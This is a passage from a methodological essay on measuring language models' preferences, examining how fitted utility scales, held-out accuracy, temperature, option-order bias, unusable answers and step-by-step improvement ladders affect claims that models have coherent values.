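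The formula also gives the same result for a chooser that flips a new coin each time someone asks about two outcomes in the same tier. Every probability inside a tier is then one half, and the chance of a cycle is 1/8 + 1/8, again a quarter. This chooser is indifferent within tiers, which is entirely coherent. If the researchers take twenty answers per pair, average confidence is 100% for the chooser with fixed answers and about 92% for the indifferent one. GPT-4o's 90.3% is closer to the indifferent chooser, which is some evidence that its preferences are coherent. But it could still make firm, haphazard choices in some pairs, because 90.3% is only an average.

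### New pairs of familiar outcomes

Holding out pairs does prevent overfitting from inflating the measured accuracy. Suppose choices within a tier are coin flips, and the fitting data compares each outcome with 25 others from its own tier. A scale that ranks outcomes by their number of wins would match about 61% of the fitted choices within the tier, purely by overfitting. It would match 50% of the held-out choices from the same tier, as it should, because it has found no order there.

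The split doesn't test whether the scale applies to outcomes outside the list. No rule links an outcome's fitted mean to the content of its description, so an outcome that appears in no fitting pair has no mean to compare. When a pair contains one such outcome, the best available strategy is to guess that the familiar outcome wins if it ranks in the upper half of the list and loses if it ranks in the lower half. For five tiers, this guess is right 74% of the time. When both outcomes are unfamiliar, accuracy drops to 50%.

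The linear probes that Mazeika and colleagues train could provide a better test, since a probe can compute a utility for any description, including that of a new outcome. For that test, the probes would have to predict choices about outcomes absent from their training data, but the paper describes only training them on the same preference data as before.

The distinction matters for another result in that paper, a demonstration of how to change a model's values. The researchers simulated a citizen assembly. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and each citizen voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce the votes. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

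These test questions come from the same kind of split. There were 373 outcomes and 12,746 questions, 10,196 of them used for training, so an average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. The 90.6% therefore shows that the training carries over to new pairings of outcomes that already appeared many times in training. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that the new values generalise to new scenarios. The trained model's position on a separate set of US policy proposals also moved, which is better evidence for this claim, provided that those proposals were not among the 373 outcomes.

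### Close pairs in the fit, random pairs in the test

Adaptive selection of fitting pairs makes the tier chooser's score look even better. It favours pairs with similar utilities, which for this chooser are in the same tier, so much of the fitting data would be coin flips.

Suppose three-quarters of the 8,965 fitting pairs lie inside a tier. The scale would then match about 71% of the choices in the fitting data and about 90% of those in the test data, because the test pairs are easier. A fitted model usually does worse on new data, so a careful researcher would check for a leak between the two sets, but there is none here.

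Expected accuracy may rise further if the researchers draw the test pairs from those left over after fitting, because close pairs are rarer among them. In this example, 18,026 of the remaining 115,785 pairs lie inside a tier, which is 15.6% instead of 19.8%, and the expected accuracy rises from 90.1% to 92.2%. Setting the test pairs aside before fitting would avoid this. The paper states only that the test pairs are randomly sampled and held out, which could describe either procedure.

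Random test pairs are the right choice for estimating how often the scale correctly predicts the preference in a random pair from the list, and a test on close pairs alone would understate that accuracy. But it is a mistake to treat the result as the accuracy on pairs that the fitted scale places close together.

### Misordered dollar amounts

The fitted scale can also be disordered when the chooser's preferences are orderly. The exchange-rate experiments, which compare quantities of different goods, included gifts of money as a yardstick. When an outside researcher reran the published code, the scale sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, but the models seemed to pick the larger amount whenever a question compared two amounts of money directly.

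At the sampling density of the main experiment, a random pair has only a 7% chance of entering the fitting data, so the positions of the two amounts on the scale usually depend only on how each compared with other outcomes. Both beat the kayak, and both lose to a large drop in global poverty. These comparisons hardly separate the two amounts, so small chance differences in sampling can decide which ends up higher.

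In a public exchange about these results, a member of the original group replied that the dollar amounts often come out in the right order with exhaustive sampling, where the model answers every pair. The number of pairs was a compromise between precision and cost, and noisy data should produce some swaps between neighbouring amounts. This seems a fair defence of the models, because comparing each amount with all 499 other options instead of about 36 includes the direct comparison between neighbours and gives nearly fourteen times as many indirect ones.

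It is weaker as a defence of the scale. In the same reply, the researchers recalled from preliminary experiments that the utilities from sparse and exhaustive sampling correlated at between 0.90 and 0.97. If the utilities are normally distributed, two scales with correlation ρ put a random pair in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 86% for a correlation of 0.90 and 92% for 0.97. So between 8% and 14% of pairs would change order when the researchers collected more data, and most of these would be pairs with similar utilities.

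Such errors also affect the placement of other outcomes. If the scale puts $10 too high, it tends to overrate the outcomes that beat $10 in the fitting data. The outside researcher suggested using a sample of pairs to check that a model always prefers more money to less, and then building that ordering into the fit. This would probably help with money and numbers of lives, but it can't help with kayaks and domain names, because nobody knows their right order in advance.

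The scale misorders amounts that the chooser ranks consistently, and it imposes an order on the five tiers, where the choices have none. Held-out accuracy counts both errors as misses and doesn't distinguish between them.

### A coarse order is still an order

The best reply to the tier example is that it describes reasonable values. A person who ranks catastrophes below nuisances and nuisances below windfalls, but picks more or less at random between a kayak and a domain name, clearly cares about something. If two outcomes are almost equally good, it may not matter much which one the person picks.

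A small calculation supports this. Suppose whoever relies on the chooser assigns the outcomes values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the five tiers divide that range into fifths. Across random pairs, choosing by coin flip yields an average value of 0.500, always choosing the better outcome yields 0.667, and the tier chooser gets 0.660. The tier chooser picks the worse outcome in 10% of pairs but loses only 4% of what perfect choice would gain over coin flips, because all its mistakes are between outcomes close in value. With ten tiers, the loss is 1%.

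Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make a similar argument about language models that judge text. Developers often rank texts or rival systems by asking a model which of two texts is better, and they distrust judges that contradict themselves. Brocai and Becker argue that this distrust is often misplaced, since most contradictions occur on close pairs and do little harm to the final ranking.

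The theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to Thurstone's but has logistic noise. If one text is stronger than another by Δ, the model gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e^−Δ) of winning, and the log-probabilities of the two verdicts differ by Δ. At Δ = 0.2, the stronger text wins 55% of the time. The expected verdict is then only 1.2 times as likely as the reverse, so a reversed verdict gives almost no information about the judge. At Δ = 4, the stronger text wins 98% of the time, and the expected verdict is 55 times as likely as the reverse.

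Brocai and Becker first tested the idea in a simulation. Every judge agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60% of pairs, and the judges differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The disagreements ranged from being spread evenly over all pairs to being only on pairs far apart in strength. The judges' rankings matched the true ranking much less closely when the disagreements were all on far-apart pairs. The differences shrank when Brocai and Becker set the overall agreement higher.

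They then ran six small models on two collections of 200 texts. One contains school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other contains student essays with human grades from 1 to 6. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and counts as consistent on a pair if it chose the same text both times. The table shows results for four of the models on the reading passages. Close pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in the teachers' ranking, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest.

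| Judge | Consistency, close pairs | Consistency, far pairs | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

GPT-5.4-nano is the most consistent of the four models on close pairs, but two of the others produce much better rankings. Gemma-3-4B reverses its verdict on 78% of all pairs when the texts swap places, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet Gemma's ranking is not significantly worse.

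Across the twelve combinations of judge and collection, the rank correlation between consistency and ranking quality was 0.90 for far pairs, 0.25 for close pairs and 0.56 for all pairs together. Only the correlation for far pairs was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Twelve points from six models is a small sample, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge, so there could be moderate effects even where the measured correlations are weak.

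They counted intransitive triads, treating a pair as a tie if the judge's verdict changed with the order of the texts. Full cycles made up 0.0% of triads for every judge on both collections. Nearly all the violations were triads in which the judge tied A with B and B with C but not A with C, and these made up between 3.6% and 29.3% of all triads. The tier chooser with fixed answers would have shown about 1% full cycles, so the disorder in these judges looks like indecision between similar texts, and hardly like firm circular preferences.

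This supports the reply, because firm cycles are harder to excuse. An agent that firmly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x might pay a small fee for each of three swaps and end up with the outcome it started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump. An indifferent agent has no reason to pay. However, the evidence concerns how easy texts are to read and how good essays are, and training gives models something like a shared standard for both. The same may not hold for preferences between very different outcomes, such as a kayak and AI citizenship in Japan.

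Brocai and Becker measure success by rank correlation, which is itself insensitive to the order of similar items. A ranking that has the five tiers in the right order but shuffles the items within each tier at random still has a correlation of 0.96 with the true ranking. The judges in the study score between 0.67 and 0.83, so they still make many mistakes about the coarse order, and improving on far pairs would help them most. Brocai and Becker write that close pairs will matter more as judges improve, for instance when the task is to rank leading systems of nearly equal quality. They chose small models partly because larger ones come close to the maximum score on these texts. If a utility scale predicts a model's choices with 92% accuracy, the coarse order of that model's preferences is probably no longer in doubt.

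### Conclusions that depend on the fine order

How far the reply succeeds depends on how the utilities will be used. Several of Mazeika and colleagues' findings need only a coarse order. For example, they report that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest overlapping training data as the cause. If the outcomes are evenly spread, two choosers that share the same five tiers but nothing else would have utilities with a correlation of about 0.96. The finding could therefore be true of the models' broad values even if they differ on the details. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of whether a model would accept a change in its values also depends mainly on reversals between outcomes with very different utilities.

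Exchange rates are a different matter. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the utilities of N units of each good X,

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

and find the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. If the curves for goods X and Y have the same slope a, then one unit of Y is worth

exp( (b_Y − b_X) / a )

units of X. The exponential turns modest differences in utility into large ratios. Suppose, with an invented slope, that a tenfold increase in the number of lives saved raises the utility by 0.5, and that utilities lie evenly between −3 and 3, which is roughly the range the paper gives for its own results. Ten equal tiers would then each be 0.6 wide. An exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life corresponds to a utility gap of 0.5, which fits inside a single tier. With five tiers, outcomes that differ by a factor of 250 could share a tier. A chooser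 could therefore have a held-out accuracy of 95% and no consistent view about a tenfold ratio.

The group has a partial answer to this. They report that the logarithmic curves often fit the utilities very well, and they drop any good whose mean squared error exceeds 0.05. Arbitrary choices among similar quantities would scatter the points around the curve, so a good fit is evidence that the utilities have some fine structure. At that cutoff, the typical error is √0.05, or 0.22 units of utility, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in quantity under the invented slope. Averaging over several quantities would reduce the error, and a tenfold ratio could well remain despite it.

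Dropping the goods that fail the test makes the rest look more orderly than the whole list. A smooth curve for American lives mostly shows that the model prefers saving more Americans to saving fewer, a fairly undemanding preference. The exchange rate depends on the vertical distance between the American and Japanese curves, so it depends on comparisons between countries at similar utilities. The 92.0% doesn't cover those comparisons, because it comes from the list of 500 outcomes, while the exchange rates come from separate lists of goods and quantities.

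The same difficulty arises in identifying what a model would choose above everything else. The tier chooser has a hundred equally good top choices, but the fitted scale will still rank one of them first. Whether real models are this haphazard about similar outcomes is an empirical question, though they sometimes fail to choose the better outcome even when it is plainly a slightly improved version of the other.

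## How do temperature, option order and unusable answers change the score?

A utility scale is fitted to frequencies, such as 15 picks out of 20, which depend partly on researchers' decisions. Researchers set the sampling temperature, choose how to combine the two orders of each question, and decide how to handle replies that contain neither "A" nor "B". These decisions can change the accuracy by several points without any change to the model.

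### Temperature rescales a fixed leaning

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word it could write next. Suppose that only "A" and "B" have a realistic chance and that the logit of "A" is higher by d. At temperature T, the model answers "A" with probability

P(A) = σ(d/T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where σ stands for the logistic function and not, as in the Thurstonian model, for a standard deviation. The difference d comes from the model, and T from whoever runs the experiment. Changing T can't reverse a leaning, but it can make the same leaning look weak or overwhelming. A logit difference of 0.4 gives a choice probability of 60% at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the model always gives the answer with the higher logit, so even the slightest leaning looks like certainty. (Models that write out their reasoning before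 they answer are more complicated, because the temperature also affects the reasoning, and through it d.)

Halving the temperature doubles every logit difference, which has about the same effect as doubling the spread-to-noise ratio r. For a perfectly Thurstonian chooser, increasing r from 3 (the rough estimate for GPT-4o) to 6 raises the best possible accuracy on single answers from 90% to 95% and cuts the share of cyclic triads from 2.7% to 0.7%. Someone who compared the two sets of answers without knowing the temperatures would probably conclude that the lower-temperature answers came from a model with more coherent preferences.

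Temperature affects majority labels less than it affects single answers, because taking a majority only requires identifying the direction of the leaning, which is the same at every temperature. The table shows how often a single answer and a majority of 20 independent answers match the leaning, counting ties as half a match.

| Temperature | d = 0.4, single answer | d = 0.4, majority of 20 | d = 1, single answer | d = 1, majority of 20 |
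|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 81% | 73% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 96% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With unlimited samples, the majority would be right at any temperature. With 20, temperature still matters for close pairs. When d is 0.4, changing the temperature between 1 and 0.5 affects the majority even more than the single answer. But most lists contain few pairs that close. Averaged over a whole list, doubling r from 1 to 2 raises the best possible accuracy by ten points for single answers and by five for majorities of 20.

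These figures hold only if the 20 answers are independent, which they may not always be. An outside researcher who repeatedly put one question to GPT-4o-mini sometimes saw a split of about 60 to 40 in favour of one option and sometimes about 90 to 10 in favour of the other. Each split tended to persist over several requests. A member of the original group replied that they had not had this problem and that their exchange rates were nearly identical from run to run. If answers come in such streaks, 20 of them carry less information than 20 independent answers would.

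Mazeika and colleagues usually sampled at temperature 1.0, but they also tested other temperatures on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Within each model, the fitted means from different temperatures correlated above 0.99. The number of samples per question made more difference than temperature, at least for GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that the temperature hardly affects the order of the outcomes in these two models. It is weak evidence about accuracy, because halving the temperature should roughly double every mean, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Decisiveness and the accuracy on single answers could therefore rise a lot even if the correlation were exactly 1. Two models from one developer also can't show whether the temperature affects the relation between accuracy and scale, which the group inferred from 23 models.

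Later studies don't all use the same temperature. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a temperature of 0 for its preference questions and describes this as matching the protocol of *Utility Engineering*, although that paper reports 1.0. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on moral dilemmas, jokes and factual comparisons, and sampled each at the default temperature in its configuration. Defaults can differ between models, so some of the difference in how decisive two models look may come from temperature.

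### Position and ties

Once researchers pool the two orders, a model that always answers "A" has picked each outcome exactly 50% of the time. This pulls the two means together in the fit, which seems reasonable. Held-out accuracy is harder to calculate because a tied pair has no winner to predict, and the hard labels that Mazeika and colleagues use don't specify how to treat a pair at exactly 50%. Suppose that 10% of the held-out pairs are tied and that the scale correctly predicts the winner in 95% of the others. The accuracy is then 95% if the researchers drop the ties, 90.5% if they count each as half right, and 85.5% if they count each as a miss. About a tenth of the pairs in Autenrieth's study of GPT-5.1 were tied, so 10% is a realistic figure.

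The rule also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models are each indifferent in 20% of pairs, and a scale correctly predicts the favoured option in 97% of the rest. When indifferent, one model always answers "A", which produces a tie on every such pair. The other picks at random each time, which produces a tie on only 18% of them, because 20 random answers usually favour one option. No scale can predict which option that will be.

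Two models can have equally orderly preferences but handle indifference differently, one by answering "A" and the other by answering at random. If researchers drop ties, the first model scores 97% and the second 89%. If they give ties half credit, both score about 88%. Average confidence on the pairs where the models are indifferent is lower for the first model, at 50%, than for the second, at 59%. Half credit seems the fairest of these rules because it doesn't reward a model for how it handles indifference.

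Mazeika and colleagues find that order effects become rarer in larger models, so the rule for ties could affect both the scores of individual models and how scores change with model size.

### Does "always A" express indifference?

An appendix to *Utility Engineering* argues that order effects are a strategy language models use to express indifference when the question doesn't allow them to say so. The main example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o picks the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000, and the money in both orders when it is $10,000. At $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders. Its choice therefore shifts from the car to the money as the sum rises, and position decides only somewhere in between.

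Mazeika and colleagues found that averaging answers over both option orders before fitting a scale markedly improves held-out accuracy for a wide range of models. They also found that within a model, the order effect tends to go in the same direction whenever confidence is low, much as people who don't care about a question on a form may tick the first box every time. In a sample of five low-confidence pairs per model, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

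In the online discussion of the paper, some critics interpreted the same behaviour differently and posted examples in which the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. One reader concluded that the preferences are fairly weak at best and, at worst, overwhelmed by unrelated heuristics. Another replied that order is one of many sources of variance in the answers, that the Thurstonian model already allows for such variance, and that the variance shrinks as models get larger.

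A simple model helps to compare these positions. Let d be the model's leaning towards x, measured in logits, and let b be a constant pull towards whatever is labelled "A". The logit difference in favour of x is then d + b when x is Option A and d − b when it is Option B. At temperature 1, the frequency after averaging is

P(x ≻ y) = ½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

If b is much larger than d, the model answers "A" nearly every time in both orders, even if d isn't zero. This could explain the car example as well as indifference does. GPT-4o could have a slight preference between the car and $3,000 that is too weak to overcome its bias toward "A", and stronger preferences when the sum is $1,000 or $10,000.

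Better accuracy after averaging over both option orders doesn't show whether a model that always answers "A" does so out of indifference or habit, either. Without averaging, the label on an "always A" pair records which outcome came first, which no utility scale can predict. Averaging turns the label into a tie, which removes the unpredictable part in both cases. Some of the improvement may also come from changes to the test itself, since averaging presumably replaces firm labels with ties in the held-out pairs too. A constant pull toward one position would also go in the same direction on every close pair, as the group observed.

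The appendix shows that averaging is a sensible correction. Its stronger claim, that models have learned to answer "A" to signal neutrality, is plausible but not well tested. Even the outside researcher who criticised the exchange rates said the argument made a lot of sense.

The difference matters because averaging can hide a real preference. The same researcher asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving a person from terminal illness and receiving $30. With the money as Option B, the model had a 68% probability of choosing the money. With the options swapped, it had a 99.999% probability of choosing to save the person. The model therefore favoured Option B in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, the probability of saving the person is 66%, which looks like a mild preference.

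In the simple model, though, the two probabilities correspond to logit differences of −0.75 and 11.5 in favour of saving the person. That implies a preference of 5.4 for saving the person and a bias of 6.1 towards "B". Without the bias, the model would choose to save the person 99.5% of the time. The preference is therefore strong, even though position outweighs it here, as the critics say. The two probabilities are disputed, because a member of the original group tried the same prompt and got over 95% for saving the person. When the researcher reworded the options so that taking the money clearly meant the person would die, GPT-4o-mini chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time in either position.

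A lower temperature makes this problem worse. With a leaning of 0.4 and a pull of 2, the averaged frequency is 54% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1 it is 50%, because the model almost always follows the pull in both orders. Without the pull, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would have raised the frequency to 98%. At temperature 0, a pair becomes an exact tie if the pull exceeds the leaning, and unanimous otherwise.

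### Is order just another source of variance?

For accuracy, option order is one more source of variance. In the simple model, the averaged frequency is above 50% exactly when d is positive. With enough samples, the favoured outcome is therefore still chosen more often, and a scale can put the outcomes in the correct order.

It is less convincing as a description of the data. A Thurstonian model draws new random noise each time, but the pull is constant and the experimenter knows the option order in each question. The table compares the averaged frequencies for a pull of 4 at temperature 1 with a Thurstonian curve that matches them at a leaning of 4.

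| Leaning d, in logits | Average over both orders | Thurstonian curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 63% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 6 | 94% | 84% |
| 8 | 99% | 91% |

The averaged frequencies stay near 50% when the model only slightly prefers one option and then rise steeply as the preference grows, whereas the Thurstonian curve rises gradually. Treating order as ordinary noise will therefore make the fit overstate how often the model picks the better option in close pairs and understate it in easy ones. This would barely change accuracy, but it would increase log loss. Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each outcome, but this doesn't solve the problem, because whether the frequencies stay near 50% depends on the gap between two outcomes and not on either one alone.

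Several tests could distinguish indifference from a constant pull. The most direct is to look at the word probabilities on pairs where the preference is firm, such as the car against $10,000. If "A" is only a placeholder for indifference, swapping the options should do little more than swap the probabilities of "A" and "B". A constant pull would still shift the logit difference between the car and the money by 2b from one order to the other, although the sampled answers would look identical. This test requires access to the probabilities, which the outside researcher obtained for OpenAI's models.

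The probabilities on "always A" pairs can also reveal a weak preference. A model might answer "A" with a probability of 99.9% when x comes first and 95% when y does. If x also tends to do better than y against other outcomes, the model has a weak preference for x that the sampled answers don't show. If the model were truly indifferent, such small differences should not predict how x and y do against other outcomes.

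One could also add a "no preference" reply and check whether the model uses it on the same pairs, although the extra option might change the other answers. Another test is to raise the sum slightly. Suppose GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders for the car against $2,500 and again for the car against $3,500, while always preferring $3,500 to $2,500. It can't be indifferent in both comparisons and have a utility function, because the car would then have the same utility as two sums whose utilities differ.

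An order effect could come from an option's letter or its position. In the standard prompt, the two can't be told apart because the first option is always Option A. Chawla and colleagues separate them by labelling the options with random letters. They also analyse each order separately and still find choices that no single ranking of the options explains, so order effects can't fully explain the inconsistency in the models they tested.

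### Refusals and other unusable answers

Models sometimes refuse to choose, give an explanation that names neither option, or use the wrong format. Researchers can drop such replies, ask again until they get a usable one, or split the vote evenly between the two options. Chawla and colleagues drop them, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* splits the vote.

Suppose a model picks x in 90% of its usable answers, but 40% of its answers are unusable. Dropping them leaves the frequency at 90%. Retrying gives the same result on average, provided that each attempt is independent of the last. With half votes, the frequency becomes

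0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

This considerably affects any measure that uses probabilities. In the Thurstonian model, the gap between the two means drops from 1.28 to 0.64 units of noise. The lowest possible log loss on this pair rises from 0.325 to 0.573, so the fit looks much worse even if the usable answers follow one ordering perfectly.

Counting each unusable answer as half a vote for each option, instead of dropping it, adds the same amount to both sides, so the winner never changes. If 12 of 20 answers are usable and 11 of them favour x, dropping the rest gives 11 to 1 and half votes give 15 to 5. The hard labels differ only when a pair has no usable answers, in which case dropping leaves the pair out and half votes produce a tie. Half votes can still affect accuracy indirectly, because they change the frequencies that determine the fitted means.

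Which rule is better depends on why the model gave no usable answer. If it makes formatting errors at random, regardless of the outcomes being compared, half votes understate how strong its preferences are. A model that often makes such errors will seem less decisive than one with identical preferences and better formatting. If small models make more formatting errors than large ones, half votes would make decisiveness appear to increase with scale.

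A refusal may mean that the model finds neither option acceptable or can't decide between them. In that case, dropping refusals removes the hardest pairs from the test. Suppose that, if the model answered every pair, a scale would predict 95% of choices in four-fifths of the pairs and 60% in the remaining fifth, which are moral dilemmas. The overall accuracy would be 88%. If the model refuses every dilemma and the researchers drop those pairs, the accuracy rises to 95%. If they count each refusal as half a vote for each option and give half credit for ties, it is 86%.

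Retrying carries a different risk, because it can hide refusals. If a model refuses nineteen times and then answers "B", that answer looks like any other in the data. If the researchers retry until they have 20 usable answers, the pair may end up with a frequency of 90%, with no record that the model declined to choose in most of its attempts. When a model avoids a question almost every time, it is doubtful that its few answers describe a preference in any useful sense.

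Unusable answers can also undo the correction for option order. Suppose a model is asked ten times in each order and always chooses "A", the first option, when it gives a usable answer. With x listed first, all ten answers are usable and favour x. With y listed first, only four are usable, and these favour y. If researchers pool the usable answers, x gets 10 out of 14, or 71%. Counting each of the six unusable answers as half a vote for x reduces this to 13 out of 20, or 65%. Neither figure reflects a preference for x, because the model chose whichever option came first.

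The solution is to calculate the frequency separately for each order, which gives 100% and 0%, and then average the two to get 50%. Chawla and colleagues do this in one of their checks. If only one order has usable answers, they use that order alone. This seems unavoidable, but it means that the pull towards "A" again counts as a preference for that pair.

### Random answers and weak preferences

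A choice frequency of 74% can mean that a model has a mild preference, or that it has a strong one but sometimes answers at random. Chawla and colleagues use a formula that allows for both, which they take from work by Jerdee and Newman on luck and skill in competitions:

p_ij = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(θ_i − θ_j)

Here θ_i and θ_j are the utilities of the two items. With probability α the model picks either item with equal chance, and otherwise it chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. (This α is different from the sensitivity parameter α in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*.) Chawla and colleagues add α because language models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may say they are picking at random.

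The same formula describes the half-vote rule, because counting 40% of the answers as half votes changes the expected frequency just as flipping a coin 40% of the time would. With α = 0.4 and a 90% preference, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, as before. In principle, fitting it to half-vote data could recover the original preference.

One pair isn't enough to distinguish random answers from a smaller utility gap. A frequency of 74% fits a gap of 1.05 with no random answers and a gap of 2.20 with a random share of α = 0.4 equally well. The two explanations predict different frequencies for other pairs, especially those with a larger gap.

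| Explanation | Original pair | Pair with twice the gap | Highest possible frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, α = 0 | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Strong preference, α = 0.4 | 74% | 79% | 80% |

If a model answers at random a fraction α of the time, it can choose an outcome at most 1 − α/2 of the time, however strongly it prefers that outcome. If it picks the $500,000 over the asteroid strike only 80% of the time, about 40% of its answers are probably random. Easy pairs like this are very useful for estimating α, though we learn little from them about how the model ranks similar outcomes.

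Without the extra term, a few random answers can distort the whole scale. Suppose two items have a utility gap of 6, so the worse one should win about once in 400 comparisons. A random answer that favours the worse item adds 6.0 to the total log loss. The fit can reduce this penalty only by shrinking the gap, which makes the model look less decisive on this pair and probably on others. With α = 0.05, the same answer adds only 3.6, because the formula allows for occasional random answers.

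Held-out accuracy with majority labels barely drops when some of a model's answers are random. If a model answers at random 40% of the time and otherwise picks the better option 90% of the time, a single answer is right 74% of the time, but the majority of 20 answers is right 99% of the time. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could easily miss that 40% of the answers were unrelated to the options, though average confidence and log loss would both show a problem.

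The formula is a limited treatment of refusals. Chawla and colleagues drop unusable replies before fitting, so α can capture only the cases in which a model picks at random and gives a usable answer. α is also the same for every pair within one ordering, although their explanation suggests that random answers should be more common in hard ethical cases. If a model answers at random only when the options are close, a constant α will overstate the randomness on easy pairs or understate it on close ones. Chawla and colleagues also fit a mixture of several orderings, each with its own α. This makes the fit more flexible, but α still doesn't vary with the difficulty of a pair within an ordering.

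A tendency to answer "A" on close pairs causes the same problem. After averaging, these pairs have frequencies near 50%, as if α were close to 1, while pairs with a large gap look as if α were 0. No single α fits both kinds of pair, so a fit to the averaged frequencies would have to treat some of the position effect as weak preference. But the option order is known for every question, so a model of the individual answers could include the pull b as a separate term and estimate it along with the utilities.

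## Do models keep their preferences when an outcome is improved step by step?

If a model would rather give a person ten minutes of happiness than save an alligator, it should also prefer ten minutes of stronger happiness to saving the alligator. This follows from transitivity. Let A⁺ be an improved version of A. If A⁺ ≻ A and A ≻ B, then A⁺ ≻ B, so a model that picks B over A⁺ has a preference cycle.

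Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle in *Incoherent Values?* to test the claim that language models have coherent values. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, added better and worse versions of each, and checked whether the models' choices moved in the right direction. The method needs no fitted utility scale. It also tests how models order similar outcomes, which accuracy over a varied list reveals little about.

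They cite the philosopher Caspar Hare for the principle, but his *Take the sugar* (2010) describes people to whom it doesn't fully apply. Someone may have no preference between A and B, prefer A⁺ to A, and still have no preference between A⁺ and B. Such a person has no ranking of A against B, which violates completeness. If they were merely indifferent between A and B, any improvement to A would make them prefer it to B. If a questionnaire forced them to choose, they might pick A over B and then B over A⁺, but these picks wouldn't contradict each other, because neither would express a preference.

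Ajayi and colleagues try to screen out unusual cases, but they check only the versions of one outcome. They don't check whether a model can rank that outcome against an unrelated one, and a person's happiness and an alligator's life are arguably hard to compare.

### One hundred ladders

Ajayi and colleagues started with 510 outcomes in 30 categories. They dropped outcomes with no clear direction of improvement, such as jobs and films, and those that vary only in quantity, such as gifts of money. That left 146 outcomes in 12 categories. For each one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified a property that makes the outcome more or less desirable and wrote three worse versions and three better ones, forming a seven-step ladder with the original outcome at step 4. Human reviewers checked the ladders and found 35 that needed revision.

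The slides that accompany the paper, the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, show a complete ladder in which a person is happy for ten minutes at every step. The person feels a faint flicker of contentment at step 1, a notably strong happiness at step 5, and a happiness more intense than any before at step 7.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 audited the ladders in three ways:

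- It compared every two steps of a ladder in both orders. A ladder passed if GPT-5.5 picked the higher step in at least 95% of the 42 answers, and 123 ladders did.
- It sorted the seven shuffled steps of each ladder from worst to best. It recovered the exact order for 109 ladders.
- It judged ten times, for each step up, whether the change affected only the intended property. Only 9 ladders passed outright and 22 failed. The other 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers kept them.

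One hundred ladders passed all three tests. At most 9 of these have firm evidence that each step changes only one property, but the test depends mainly on whether the model being tested ranks the steps in the same order as the ladder. If a model prefers step 5 to step 4 for any reason, transitivity requires it to prefer step 5 to everything it ranks below step 4.

The main experiment paired each step of every ladder with the same 30 comparison statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death. The models answered each of the 210 pairs per ladder 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature 0. The 16 model configurations included GPT-5.4 in three sizes, Opus 4.6, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai, Mistral and Meta. Several models appear twice, with and without reasoning before the answer.

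One ladder and one comparison statement give a curve of seven win rates, and each configuration produces 3,000 curves. A curve passes the main test, which the researchers call strict monotonicity, if it never falls from one step to the next. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass. If the fifth value were 48%, the curve would fail.

### Right about the steps, less consistent against outside statements

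When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one in 97.3% of answers on average, but when they compared steps with outside statements, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. An unclear order of steps therefore can't explain most of the falls. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the coherence of models' values.

The table shows six of the configurations. The last column gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend by the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether the model chooses the ladder outcome more often at higher steps.

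| Configuration | Correct answers within ladders | Ladders with no wrong answer | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 72% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, no reasoning | 98.6% | 63% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, no reasoning | 97.7% | 47% | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| Ministral-3B | 90.8% | 12% | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 70% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
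| GLM-4.5 Base | not measured | not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| Average of all configurations | 97.3% | 54.5% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

The 97.3% and 59.5% figures differ partly because they are counted differently. The 97.3% is a share of individual answers, whereas a whole curve fails if it falls even once. Under the same all-or-nothing rule, the models order only 54.5% of the ladders without a wrong answer.

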